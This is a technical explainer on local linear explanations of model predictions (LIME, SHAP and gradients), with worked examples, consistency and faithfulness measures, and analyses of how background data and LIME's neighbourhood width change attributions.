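# Local linear explanations of model predictions: when they contradict themselves or misdescribe the model

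## What a local linear explanation is and what would count as inconsistency

A local linear explanation expresses one prediction of a machine-learning model as a sum of weights, one for each input feature. An analyst computes it after training the model, often without examining the model's internals. For a loan application, the explanation might give income a weight of +0.20, existing debt −0.35 and years in the present job +0.05. These weights are called attributions. The best-known ways of producing them are LIME, SHAP and gradient methods. All three approximate a complicated model with a linear one for a single input, but they construct the approximation differently.

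The model being explained is usually a classifier, a function that sorts inputs into classes such as "will repay" and "will default". Most classifiers first compute a number, the score, and then apply a cut-off. The score is often the probability of one class, with the cut-off at 0.5. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a score between −1 and 1 whose sign gives the class. The inputs at which the class changes make up the decision boundary. Explanations normally concern the score rather than the class, so applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 can get quite different explanations for the same favourable decision.

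Why bother with single predictions, when one could ask which features matter overall? Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, gave a good answer using iris flowers. Their classifier separated the species versicolor from two others, setosa and virginica. Petal size mattered for both of the others, but in opposite directions: a setosa differs from a versicolor because its petals are smaller, a virginica because they are larger. A single overall importance for petal size hides that. (Their practical interest was in drug discovery, where a chemist has one particular compound on the bench and wants to know which change would make it less toxic.)

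Local explanations are also used for debugging, because they can reveal problems that a model's accuracy doesn't. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one of its predictions put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

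Explanations also matter to the people affected by a model's predictions, such as applicants for loans, graduate programs and jobs. Many writers argue that these people have a right to an explanation, and lawyers still debate how far European data protection law and the EU's AI Act require one. Günther and colleagues point out that an unreliable explanation may do little harm to someone exploring data or debugging code, but a person contesting a decision expects one that does not mislead.

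### Three ways to draw the line

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in that 2016 paper. It needs only the ability to query the model, and it goes like this:

1. Sample. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, delete words at random; for an image, grey out patches; for a row of a table, draw new values for the features.
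2. Query. Ask the model for its score on every copy.
3. Weight by distance. Give copies close to the original a large weight and distant ones a small weight.
4. Fit. Find the linear model that best matches the scores, counting errors on the close copies most.
5. Report. Show the coefficients of that linear model, usually only the few largest.

The fitted linear model is the surrogate. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

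$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the input, *z* an altered copy, *z′* the same copy written as a list of present and absent parts, and *D* a distance. The number σ is the neighbourhood width, which sets how far from the input a copy still counts. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's in that neighbourhood.

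Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* applies the method to a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a classifier marks as spam with probability 0.99. Sampled variants of the comment score 0.99 if they keep "channel!" and 0.17 if they don't. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large positive weight and "visit" a weight of zero, which seems right.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed LIME's default implementation for tabular data, which divides each feature into four ranges and reports, for example, that "feature 3 between 1.5 and 7.8" mattered. They proved that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that features the model ignores get coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise. For models built from rectangular regions, such as decision trees, they found artefacts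 that can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly warned from the start that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

SHAP starts from a different problem, that of dividing a total fairly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value, which game theorists use to share out the winnings of a team. Imagine revealing an applicant's features to the model one at a time, in random order. Each revelation moves the expected score, and the feature just revealed gets the credit for the move. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

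$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is a set of features already revealed, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score at that stage. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so *v*(*S*) usually cannot be computed directly. SHAP fills in the missing values from a collection of examples called background data. The usual version keeps the revealed values, copies the others from a background example, runs the model, and averages the outputs over the examples. The SHAP documentation recommends using the whole training set as background for small problems and, for larger ones, either a single reference example or a summary of the data.

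Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a flat with a predicted price of €300,000, when the average prediction is €310,000. The attributions are +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, nothing for being on the second floor, and −€50,000 for a ban on cats. They sum to −€10,000, which is the difference between this prediction and the average. This property is called completeness, though Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy". It constrains the attributions only weakly, since any number of other lists also sum to −€10,000.

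The simplest local linear explanation to state is the gradient, which is the derivative of the score with respect to each feature, evaluated at the input. An entry is positive if slightly increasing the feature raises the score and negative if it lowers the score, and the entry's size is how steeply the score changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image pixels and described it as a first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function tangent to the model's surface at the input. The gradient is the limit of a local linear explanation as the neighbourhood shrinks to a point. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proved a version of this for a linear function that matches the model's slopes over randomly jittered copies of the input, showing that it converges to the gradient as the jitter goes to zero.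 Where the score is flat, as it is within each region of a decision tree, the gradient is zero for every feature.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two features, each either 0 or 1, and its score is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. All four inputs are equally likely, and we want to explain the model's score for the input (1,1).

In a LIME-style fit with equal weight on all four inputs, the first feature's coefficient is 0.5, because the score averages 0.5 when that feature is 1 and 0 when it is 0. By symmetry, the other coefficient is also 0.5. The fit's average must equal the overall average score of 0.25, so the constant is −0.25.

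| Input | Model's score | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.75 |

The line misses every point by 0.25, and no other line has a smaller total squared error.

The Shapley values here use the four inputs as background data. The expected score is 0.25 before either feature is revealed. Revealing that one feature is 1 raises it to 0.5, and revealing that the other is also 1 raises it to 1. The feature revealed first therefore contributes 0.25 and the second contributes 0.5. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.375. The two values add up to 0.75, which is the score of 1 minus the initial expected score of 0.25, so they satisfy completeness.

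The fitted line gives each feature 0.5 and the Shapley calculation gives each 0.375, and neither is a mistake. Relative to the average input, the line credits each feature with 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, or 0.5 in total, while the model's output differs by 0.75. The remaining 0.25 comes from the combination of the two features, which a line has no term for. The Shapley calculation splits it equally, adding 0.125 to each feature. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which compares LIME with SHAP, makes the general point that the two methods define importance differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

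The gradient is undefined until we specify what the model does between 0 and 1. Two models can agree on all four inputs and still have different gradients at (1,1). If one multiplies the two features, its slope there is 1 for each feature, while a model that jumps from 0 to 1 once both features pass 0.5 has a slope of zero for each.

The Shapley values also depend on the choice of background. If the background is the single example (0,0), each feature gets 0.5. If it is (0,1), the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0, because only the first differs from the background. The 0.375 is the average over the four possible single-example backgrounds.

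Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, the standard SHAP estimator and plain gradients, all fit a linear model to the original one. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. For any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest linear model. It is therefore futile to ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly conclude in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

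### Five kinds of failure

If two correct explanations can differ, a difference alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong. It helps to separate five complaints that people make about explanations.

Two inputs with opposite predictions can get the same explanation. In the example above, the equal-weight line is the same whichever input is being explained, so (0,0), with a score of 0, gets the same coefficients as (1,1), with a score of 1. Someone who accepted "0.5 and 0.5" as the reason for a favourable result would also have to accept it as the reason for an unfavourable one. Consistency requires that inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, express this as a probability that one can estimate from data. (Lundberg and Lee use the word differently, to mean that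 a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes to rely on that feature more.) Exact Shapley values over a fixed background are consistent in the first sense, since identical attributions have identical sums and hence identical scores, but only if the full list of attributions is kept. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* notes that once a user keeps only the top few features, SHAP's match with the score can fail, and that with either method the surrogate's label may contradict the model's.

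Another complaint is that attributions can change when someone changes a setting, even though the model and the input stay the same. In LIME the notorious setting is the neighbourhood width. In the two-feature example, giving the farthest input, (0,0), no weight doubles both coefficients to 1. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, proved that changing one parameter can make an important feature vanish from the explanation, even for a linear model. In SHAP the main setting is the background data. Molnar uses SHAP to explain why a classifier gave a male Adelie penguin only a 0.21 probability of being female. Bill length made the largest contribution when the background was all penguins, but body weight became the reason when it was only other Adelie penguins. Neither background is wrong, but a reader who sees only the final chart can't tell that there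 was a choice.

An explanation method is stable if repeating its explanation of the same prediction gives the same result. Repeated runs can disagree even with the same settings, for example because LIME draws its samples at random. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of the features, which is 1,048,576 subsets for 20 features. By default, the SHAP software evaluates only 2*d* + 2,048 subsets for *d* features, or 2,088 in this case. With more than 11 features it has to sample, so the result can vary from run to run. More samples improve stability, up to a point. As *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains, redrawing the background data can also change the explanation, and a background of randomly drawn rows defines a different target from a clustered summary of the same data. More computation will not remove the difference between those targets.

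Different methods may also disagree about the same prediction. The disagreement between 0.5 and 0.375 is mild, because both methods give the two features equal, positive attributions. It becomes serious when the methods rank the features differently or give one of them opposite signs. Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right about the definitions but is less convincing about how people use the results, because a reader normally draws a conclusion about the model from an attribution, and that conclusion is true or false whatever axioms the method satisfies.

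The remaining failure is that an explanation can imply something false about the model. A reader who sees 0.375 beside a feature may infer that removing the feature would lower the model's output by 0.375, but in the example it would lower it by the full 1. The reader may also infer from a non-zero attribution that the model uses the feature, and for one version of SHAP even that can be wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, studied the version that averages only over background examples agreeing with the features already revealed, which is how Lundberg and Lee originally defined the method. Suppose the model computes *y*² and ignores *x*. In nearly all the data *x* is 1 and *y* is 1 or 2, but one rare input has both equal to 5. Its score is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Learning that *x* is 5 is enough to identify the rare input,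 so *x* receives half of the 22.5 difference. On real data, with a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features, this version also gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused ones. In such cases, someone checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature would get a false alarm. The usual version, which fills in the unrevealed features without regard to the revealed ones, gives unused features zero.

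An explanation is faithful when its claims about the model's behaviour are true. Faithfulness, stability and consistency are easy to confuse, partly because a bad method can fail on all three, but none of them guarantees the others. A method that returned the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that such an explanation passes many stability tests while carrying no information, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that minimising sensitivity alone leads to one. Conversely, LIME's explanations of a linear model vary slightly from run to run but stay close to the truth.

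The constant list would at least fail on consistency once it was given to both a successful applicant and a refused one. A slightly more elaborate procedure passes that test too. It subtracts the average score from the applicant's score, credits the whole difference to the postcode, and gives every other feature zero. The result never changes on a rerun, two applicants with the same explanation always have the same score, and the attributions satisfy completeness. Yet if the model doesn't use postcodes, every non-zero explanation the procedure produces is false.

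## Two opposite predictions with the same explanation

The postcode procedure passes the consistency test despite being useless. LIME, which is far more useful, can fail the test on a model with only two features. Dasgupta and colleagues took a model that outputs 1 when its two features have the same sign and 0 when the signs differ, a variant of exclusive or (XOR). The model outputs 1 for the input (2.5, 0.5) and 0 for (−2.5, 0.5). LIME gave both predictions the same explanation, with a weight of +0.44 for the second feature and 0 for the first.

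This explanation looks odd even without considering consistency, because it puts all the weight on the second feature, which is the same for both inputs, and none on the first, which is the only one that differs.

### Where the clash comes from

For a classifier, LIME fits a line to the probability of one class. Dasgupta and colleagues used the class that the model had predicted for each input, which was class 1 for (2.5, 0.5) and class 0 for (−2.5, 0.5). Nearly all the altered copies of the first input have a positive first feature, so a copy belongs to class 1 when its second feature is positive. Nearly all the altered copies of the second input have a negative first feature, so a copy belongs to class 0 when its second feature is positive. Around both inputs, a positive second feature goes with the predicted class, so both lines have the same upward slope.

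Reversing the sign of the first feature and swapping the classes turns one fitting problem into the other. The second feature's weight must therefore be the same in both, apart from sampling noise, while the first feature's weight must change sign. The two explanations still match because the first feature's weight is zero. If the neighbourhood were wide enough for many copies to land on the far side of zero, the first feature would get a small weight, positive in one explanation and negative in the other, and the explanations would no longer be identical.

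Naming the class in each explanation removes the contradiction, because "+0.44 towards class 1" and "+0.44 towards class 0" are different statements. Fitting both lines to class 1 also removes it. The probability of class 0 is one minus the probability of class 1, so the second explanation becomes −0.44. Many LIME users avoid the contradiction without trying. According to the lime package's documentation, its explainer for tables uses class 1 by default and switches to the model's most probable classes only if the user sets the top_labels option.

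But the example is almost as odd if we hold the class fixed. The same value of the second feature now gets +0.44 in one explanation and −0.44 in the other, and the first feature, which caused the entire difference between the predictions, still gets zero.

### Inputs that LIME cannot tell apart

Dasgupta and colleagues mention another way LIME can be inconsistent, which the reply doesn't address. LIME works with a simplified representation of the input, such as a list of which words are present. They argue that inputs with the same representation get the same linear model even if their predictions differ.

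This claim is slightly too strong in general. Lundberg and Lee point out that the mapping from the simplified representation back to a real input is specific to each input, so two texts with the same words in a different order can produce different altered copies and therefore different fits. But the claim does hold for LIME's default treatment of tabular data, where Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the explanation depends only on which range each value falls into. Suppose one income range runs from 30,000 to 45,000, and the model approves loans for incomes of 40,000 or more. Two applicants who earn 35,000 and 44,000 but are otherwise alike will get opposite decisions and, apart from sampling noise, the same explanation. Both explanations are already for the same class, so fixing the class does not make them differ.

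Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a model of wine data. They explained one input, drew another from the same combination of ranges, and could not distinguish the two explanations once they allowed for sampling noise. Narrower ranges would help, as would doing without ranges altogether, but changing them has side effects. For a linear model with ten features and an input near the middle of the data, going from four ranges per feature to five pushed all ten weights close to zero. (With an odd number there is a middle range, and its average is about the same as the average of the others, which leaves LIME with almost no difference to report.)

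### Consistency and sufficiency

To measure how often such clashes occur, one needs a definition that allows for degrees. Write *f*(*x*) for the predicted class, *e*(*x*) for the explanation, and μ for the distribution of inputs that the model meets in practice. The consistency of the explanation at *x* is

$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

An explanation's consistency for a given input is the chance that an input picked at random from those with the same explanation also has the same prediction. Averaging this over all inputs gives the system's consistency. If ten applicants share an explanation and the model approves eight, consistency is 0.8 for each approved applicant and 0.2 for each refused one, so the average over the ten is 0.68.

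That average, the consistency, is also how often someone who sees only the explanation would guess the prediction correctly by guessing at random in the same proportions as the predictions. If they guess "approved" 80% of the time and "refused" 20% of the time, they will be right 68% of the time. Someone who always guesses "approved" will be right 80% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the random guesser's error rate is never more than twice that of the best guesser, so consistency is a reasonable measure of how well one can decode the prediction from the explanation. If the two XOR inputs were equally common and no other input shared their explanation, their consistency would be 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

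Their companion measure, sufficiency, is stricter about which inputs to compare:

$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x)\ \text{holds at}\ x'\bigr)$$

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency concerns only the photographs that received this explanation, while sufficiency concerns every photograph with a zebra in it, including one whose explanation was "contains a baobab tree".

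Consistency and sufficiency can differ in practice. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, explains predictions with rules instead of weights. Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. One rule covered people with no schooling beyond high school, no capital gains and a low census sampling weight. Anchors gave this rule as the explanation for 53 test records, all with the same prediction, so its consistency was 1. The rule was true of 1,690 records, of which 1,655 had that prediction, so its sufficiency was 0.98.

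It is hard to say what "holds at *x′*" means for a linear explanation. We can check whether another photograph contains a zebra, but it is unclear which other applicants "income +0.20, debt −0.35" applies to. The line is supposed to be accurate near the original input, but the explanation usually doesn't include how near. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assessed linear methods on consistency alone. *DISCRET* (2024), which uses both consistency and sufficiency to assess explanations of estimated treatment effects, likewise reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

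One could require every explanation to state the region it covers. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region together with a simple classifier, and measures how often that classifier disagrees with the model inside the region. This score is easy to game, because a region containing only the input gives perfect agreement but no information. Even without gaming, an accurate explanation can cover very little of the data. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball around it either misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all the data, where *d* is the number of features. With ten features, that is about 0.005%. SHAP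 doesn't fit the definition, since it is unclear what its region would be.

### Why SHAP passes and gradients do not

SHAP passes because of completeness. If *s*(*x*) is the score, the attributions satisfy

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x)=s(x)-\phi_0$$

where φ₀, the average score over the background data, is the same for every input. Identical attributions therefore mean identical scores, and so the same class.

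In the XOR model, suppose the background data is spread evenly over the four combinations of signs, so the average score is 0.5. Revealing one feature leaves the expected score at 0.5, because the other is equally likely to be positive or negative. Revealing the second feature changes it to 1 for (2.5, 0.5) and to 0 for (−2.5, 0.5). Each feature is revealed second in half of the orders, so the attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for the first input and (−0.25, −0.25) for the other.

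SHAP's apparent advantage over LIME comes from an unequal comparison, because both SHAP explanations concern class 1, while LIME's concern the predicted class. If SHAP had also explained the predicted class, the score to explain at (−2.5, 0.5) would have been the probability of class 0, which is 1 there against an average of 0.5. The attributions would have been (0.25, 0.25) again, so SHAP would also have given the same explanation for opposite predictions. The proof requires the explained class to stay fixed. It also requires that there be only two classes, unless the user keeps the attributions for every class. With three classes, a class with probability 0.4 is predicted if the other two have 0.3 each, but not if they have 0.5 and 0.1.

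Gradients fail for a simpler reason, which is that they give the slope of the model's score but not its value. Suppose a model has one feature and its score is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score is 0.88 at *x* = 2 and 0.12 at *x* = −2, so the predictions are opposite, but the slope is 0.105 at both points. Dasgupta and colleagues note that the gradient determines a linear function only up to a constant, and that the explanation has to include this offset. Here the two tangent lines cross the vertical axis at 0.67 and 0.33, so including the offset distinguishes the two explanations.

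### What the experiments measured

Dasgupta and colleagues estimated consistency by sampling inputs and checking, for each one, what fraction of the other inputs with the same explanation had the same prediction. An input whose explanation appears only once counts as zero, a cautious choice that has a large effect on the results.

The first experiment used 10,433 movie reviews and a linear model that classified them as positive or negative. Highlighting the word with the largest coefficient in each review scored 0.69 for consistency, Anchors scored 0.54, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37. Highlighting the entire review has a true consistency of 1, but it scored 0 because no two reviews were the same. Decision trees that served as their own explanations also have a true consistency of 1, but for a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only with 4,300 records.

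To test SHAP and LIME, the researchers trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard type of model for tabular data, on six datasets. With unmodified attributions, SHAP scored between 0 and 0.03, despite the proof, and LIME scored 0 throughout. Almost every explanation was unique, so there was almost nothing to compare. The researchers then truncated the attributions to one decimal place so that more of them would match.

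| Dataset (number of classes) | SHAP: consistency | SHAP: distinct explanations per 100 inputs | LIME: consistency | LIME: distinct explanations per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (2) | 0.48 | 70 | 0.34 | 81 |
| Chess endgames (17) | 0.00 | 100 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Avila Bible scribes (12) | 0.05 | 97 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Bank marketing (2) | 0.93 | 9 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Census income (2) | 0.95 | 8 | 0.77 | 0 |
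| Forest cover (7) | 0.68 | 36 | 0.12 | 87 |

These numbers are hard to use for comparing the methods. When nearly all the explanations are distinct, a low score mostly reflects a lack of repeats. A high score may also mean little if there are hardly any distinct explanations (the zeros in the last column are rounded). For example, if a model makes the same prediction for 93% of its inputs, giving every input the same explanation yields a consistency of 0.87. The paper doesn't report this baseline for these datasets.

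The result is more telling when only the signs of the five largest attributions are kept, which is close to what a person might remember from a bar chart. SHAP's consistency on forest cover was then 0.41, with only three distinct explanations per 100 inputs, so a shortage of repeats can't be the main reason for that score. Inputs with the same signs can still get different predictions because the signs alone don't determine the sum of the attributions.

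The consistency scores also depend on which people's predictions are being explained. Dasgupta and colleagues split the people in the census data into two groups. The first contained about three-quarters of the lower earners and a quarter of the higher earners, and the second contained everyone else. Of four methods, Anchors was the most consistent in the first group (0.93) and SHAP was the most consistent in the second (0.89).

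The XOR example proves that LIME can give opposite predictions the same explanation, but the evidence here doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary use. The samples contained almost no exact matches, and the number of approximate matches depends on how coarsely one rounds.

### Decoding the label is a low bar

Any explanation becomes consistent if it includes the predicted class. Naming the class therefore easily resolves the XOR clash, but it adds little. The reader can now recover the prediction, which they presumably already had, but learns nothing more about how the model arrived at it.

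Making the label easy to read can even mislead. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that an explanation computed for the predicted class can make that class look more probable than the model's inputs warrant, because the explanation can omit evidence against the class. They imagine a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52% risk of death, but the highlighted parts are mostly those that raise that risk, so the clinician misses findings that suggest the patient will survive.

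Other tests of faithfulness don't always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of the three is also called sufficiency, but it is the drop in the model's score when the model sees only the highlighted words. Another is the drop when it sees everything except those words. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive score, highlighting "superb" alone gets the best possible result on the first measure and the worst possible on the second, because the score doesn't drop in either case.

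*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that an explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This standard is more demanding than consistency, which requires only that the observer can recover the prediction for the input at hand. SHAP's (−0.25, −0.25) for the XOR model is consistent, since adding the two numbers to the average of 0.5 gives the correct score of 0. But reversing the sign of either input alone raises the score to 1, while reversing both leaves it at 0, so an observer who inferred from the two negative numbers that reversing both would raise the score most would be wrong.

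## How the size of the neighbourhood changes a LIME explanation

Changing LIME's neighbourhood width can shrink a feature's weight, remove it or reverse its sign, even in a model with only one feature.

### One curve, several slopes

Suppose a model's score is f(x) = x³ − 3x and we want to explain the score at x = 0. The curve falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else, and its slope at 0 is −3. To keep the arithmetic simple, draw samples *z* from a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation *s*, count them all equally, and fit a straight line. Here *s* acts as the neighbourhood width. The best-fitting slope is

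$$\frac{E[z\,f(z)]}{E[z^2]}=\frac{E[z^4]-3E[z^2]}{E[z^2]}=\frac{3s^4-3s^2}{s^2}=3s^2-3$$

Averaging the curve's slope, 3*z*² − 3, over the samples gives the same answer. In general, when the samples are normally distributed, the best-fitting slope is the average slope of the curve.

| Width *s* | Slope of the fitted line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
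| 2 | +9 | 0.46 |

R² is the share of the variation in the model's scores that the line accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a line that fits no better than a constant.

Each line in the table is the best fit to its samples. At *s* = 0.5, about 95% of the samples lie between −1 and 1, where the curve falls. At *s* = 2, about 62% lie outside that range, where the curve rises, often steeply. At *s* = 1, the falling and rising parts cancel exactly, so the model's only feature gets a weight of zero.

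In that case, readers will conclude from the zero weight that *x* doesn't matter unless they also see the R² of 0, which shows that the line has failed. The R² of 0.46 beside the slope of +9 is a weaker warning, and it weakens further as the neighbourhood grows, because R² rises towards 0.6.

Two neighbourhood sizes can also give slopes of opposite sign when both fits have a high R². An example is f(x) = x − 0.2 sin(10x), a straight line with a small ripple on it, again at x = 0. With *s* = 0.05 the fitted slope is −0.76 and R² is 0.95. With *s* = 1 the slope is +1.00 and R² is 0.98. R² measures how well a straight line fits the model at a given scale, but the reader still has to decide which scale matters.

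The same thing happens with trained models. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper trained a random forest on simulated data in which one feature had a wave-shaped effect, then explained a single prediction. The slope for that feature was −4.5 at a neighbourhood width of 0.08 and averaged +0.64 at a width of 2.

### What LIME does by default

According to the lime package's documentation, the default neighbourhood width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so it is 0.75 for one column, 2.4 for ten and 7.5 for a hundred. The documentation also states that LIME centres its samples on the average of each feature, not on the input, unless the user turns on the sample_around_instance option. With this default, only the distance weights make the explanation local.

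With a large width, those weights have little effect. *Explaining the Explainer* gives a formula for their combined effect when the samples are normally distributed. If every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the width is *w*, the weighted samples behave like unweighted ones with centre *x*/(1 + *w*²) and variance *w*²/(1 + *w*²). With ten features at the default width, the centre is only 15% of the way from the average to the input and the standard deviation is 0.92, so the "neighbourhood" is nearly the whole dataset. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), a comparison of LIME with two variants, also notes that the default width "cannot be regarded as truly local".

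The default width grows with the number of columns, so even columns that the model ignores can change an explanation. In the earlier example of the cubic at *x* = 0, suppose that *x* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the data and that LIME does not divide features into ranges. If *x* is the only column, the default width gives a slope of −1.92. The slope becomes −0.45 with nine additional columns that the model ignores, and −0.05 with 99.

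By default, LIME divides each feature into ranges at its quartiles, which the discussion so far has left out. The distance between a sample and the input is then the square root of the number of features on which they fall in different ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg give the weight as exp(−*m*/2*w*²) for *m* mismatches, which decays a little more slowly than the general formula given earlier. At the documented default kernel width, a sample that mismatches on every feature still counts 41% as much as one that matches on every feature, however many features there are.

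When the weights are this even, the explanation has a simple reading. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's weights converge to when the width is very large and there are many samples. With four ranges, a feature's weight becomes

$$\beta_j=\tfrac{4}{3}\Bigl(E\bigl[f\mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the input's range}\bigr]-E[f]\Bigr)$$

This equals the average score when the feature is in the input's range minus the average score when it is in one of the other three ranges. It compares averages over the whole dataset and has little to do with the slope at the input.

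For the cubic at x = 2, LIME's weight even has the wrong sign. The model's score there is 2, well above the average of 0, and the slope is +9. But x = 2 is in the top quartile, which starts at 0.67, and most of that quartile lies below 1.73, where the curve is negative. The average score in the quartile is therefore negative, and LIME gives *x* a weight of about −1. A user can't fix this by changing the width, because for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, the width cancels out of the formula and the weight stays the same until the fit breaks down.

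### How a feature disappears

The width matters for more complicated models. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one prediction of a smooth non-linear model of wine data at many widths, repeating each explanation 100 times. The weights were zero for the narrowest neighbourhoods and levelled off for wide ones. At intermediate widths, the weight of one of the first four features changed sign. They call this worrying because a user who trusted the explanation would report a positive influence at one width and a negative influence at another.

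*Explaining the Explainer* applies LIME to the linear model 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight further features that do not affect its output. The paper's analysis covers a simplified version of LIME that keeps the ranges but weights each sample by its distance from the input. At a neighbourhood width of 1, LIME correctly gave the eight irrelevant features zero weight, but it gave *x*₁ a weight of 11.4 and *x*₂ a weight of −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, only *x*₂ disappeared from the explanation.

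LIME compares the model's scores for samples inside the input's range with its scores for samples outside it. As the width changes, the centre of the weighted samples moves between the input's value and the feature's average. If that centre is in the middle of the range, the samples inside and outside have the same average, so a linear model's average score is also the same for both, and LIME gives the feature zero weight. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input's value is 0.5, in the range from 0 to 0.67. LIME then gives the feature zero weight at a width of about 0.69, however strongly the model depends on it.

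The package's default weights avoid this problem because they depend only on which ranges match. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that with those weights, no choice of width can erase a feature of a linear model from the explanation, though changing the number of ranges still can. They recommend keeping the width large and consider the default satisfactory. That advice suits someone who wants steady numbers, but it is less helpful for someone who wants a local explanation, given how much the default neighbourhood covers.

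### Why a narrow neighbourhood can fail

When a neighbourhood is too wide to be local, narrowing it works perfectly for the cubic because the samples move closer as *s* shrinks. LIME, however, draws its samples from a distribution that doesn't depend on the width and weights them afterwards, so narrowing the neighbourhood changes only their weights.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on wine data without grouping feature values into ranges. At a neighbourhood width of 0.1, every weight was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. R² never rose above 0.6 for the two inputs where they plotted it, and it didn't always increase with the width.

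The zeros come from LIME's fitting method, not from the model. At a width of 0.1, a sample one standard deviation from the input has a weight below 10⁻²⁰, so practically all the weight falls on the input itself, and a single point doesn't determine a slope. By default LIME fits its line with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. With almost no weight on the other samples, the penalty pushes every coefficient to zero.

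To fix this, Gaudel and colleagues propose letting the width control the sampling. Their method, S-LIME, draws samples at distances comparable to the width and counts them equally, as in the cubic example. For tabular data, it adds normally distributed noise of that size to the input. For images, it partly darkens patches instead of blacking them out. As the width shrinks, the explanation's weights approach the model's gradient. S-LIME can't handle text, because a word can't be partly present.

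They compared the two methods at the widths that gave each its best average R²:

| Model and data | LIME: R² | S-LIME: R² |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Compas (criminal justice records) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Small neural network, Compas | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Small neural network, diabetes | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Deep network (ResNet), FordA time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Deep network (VGG16), handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
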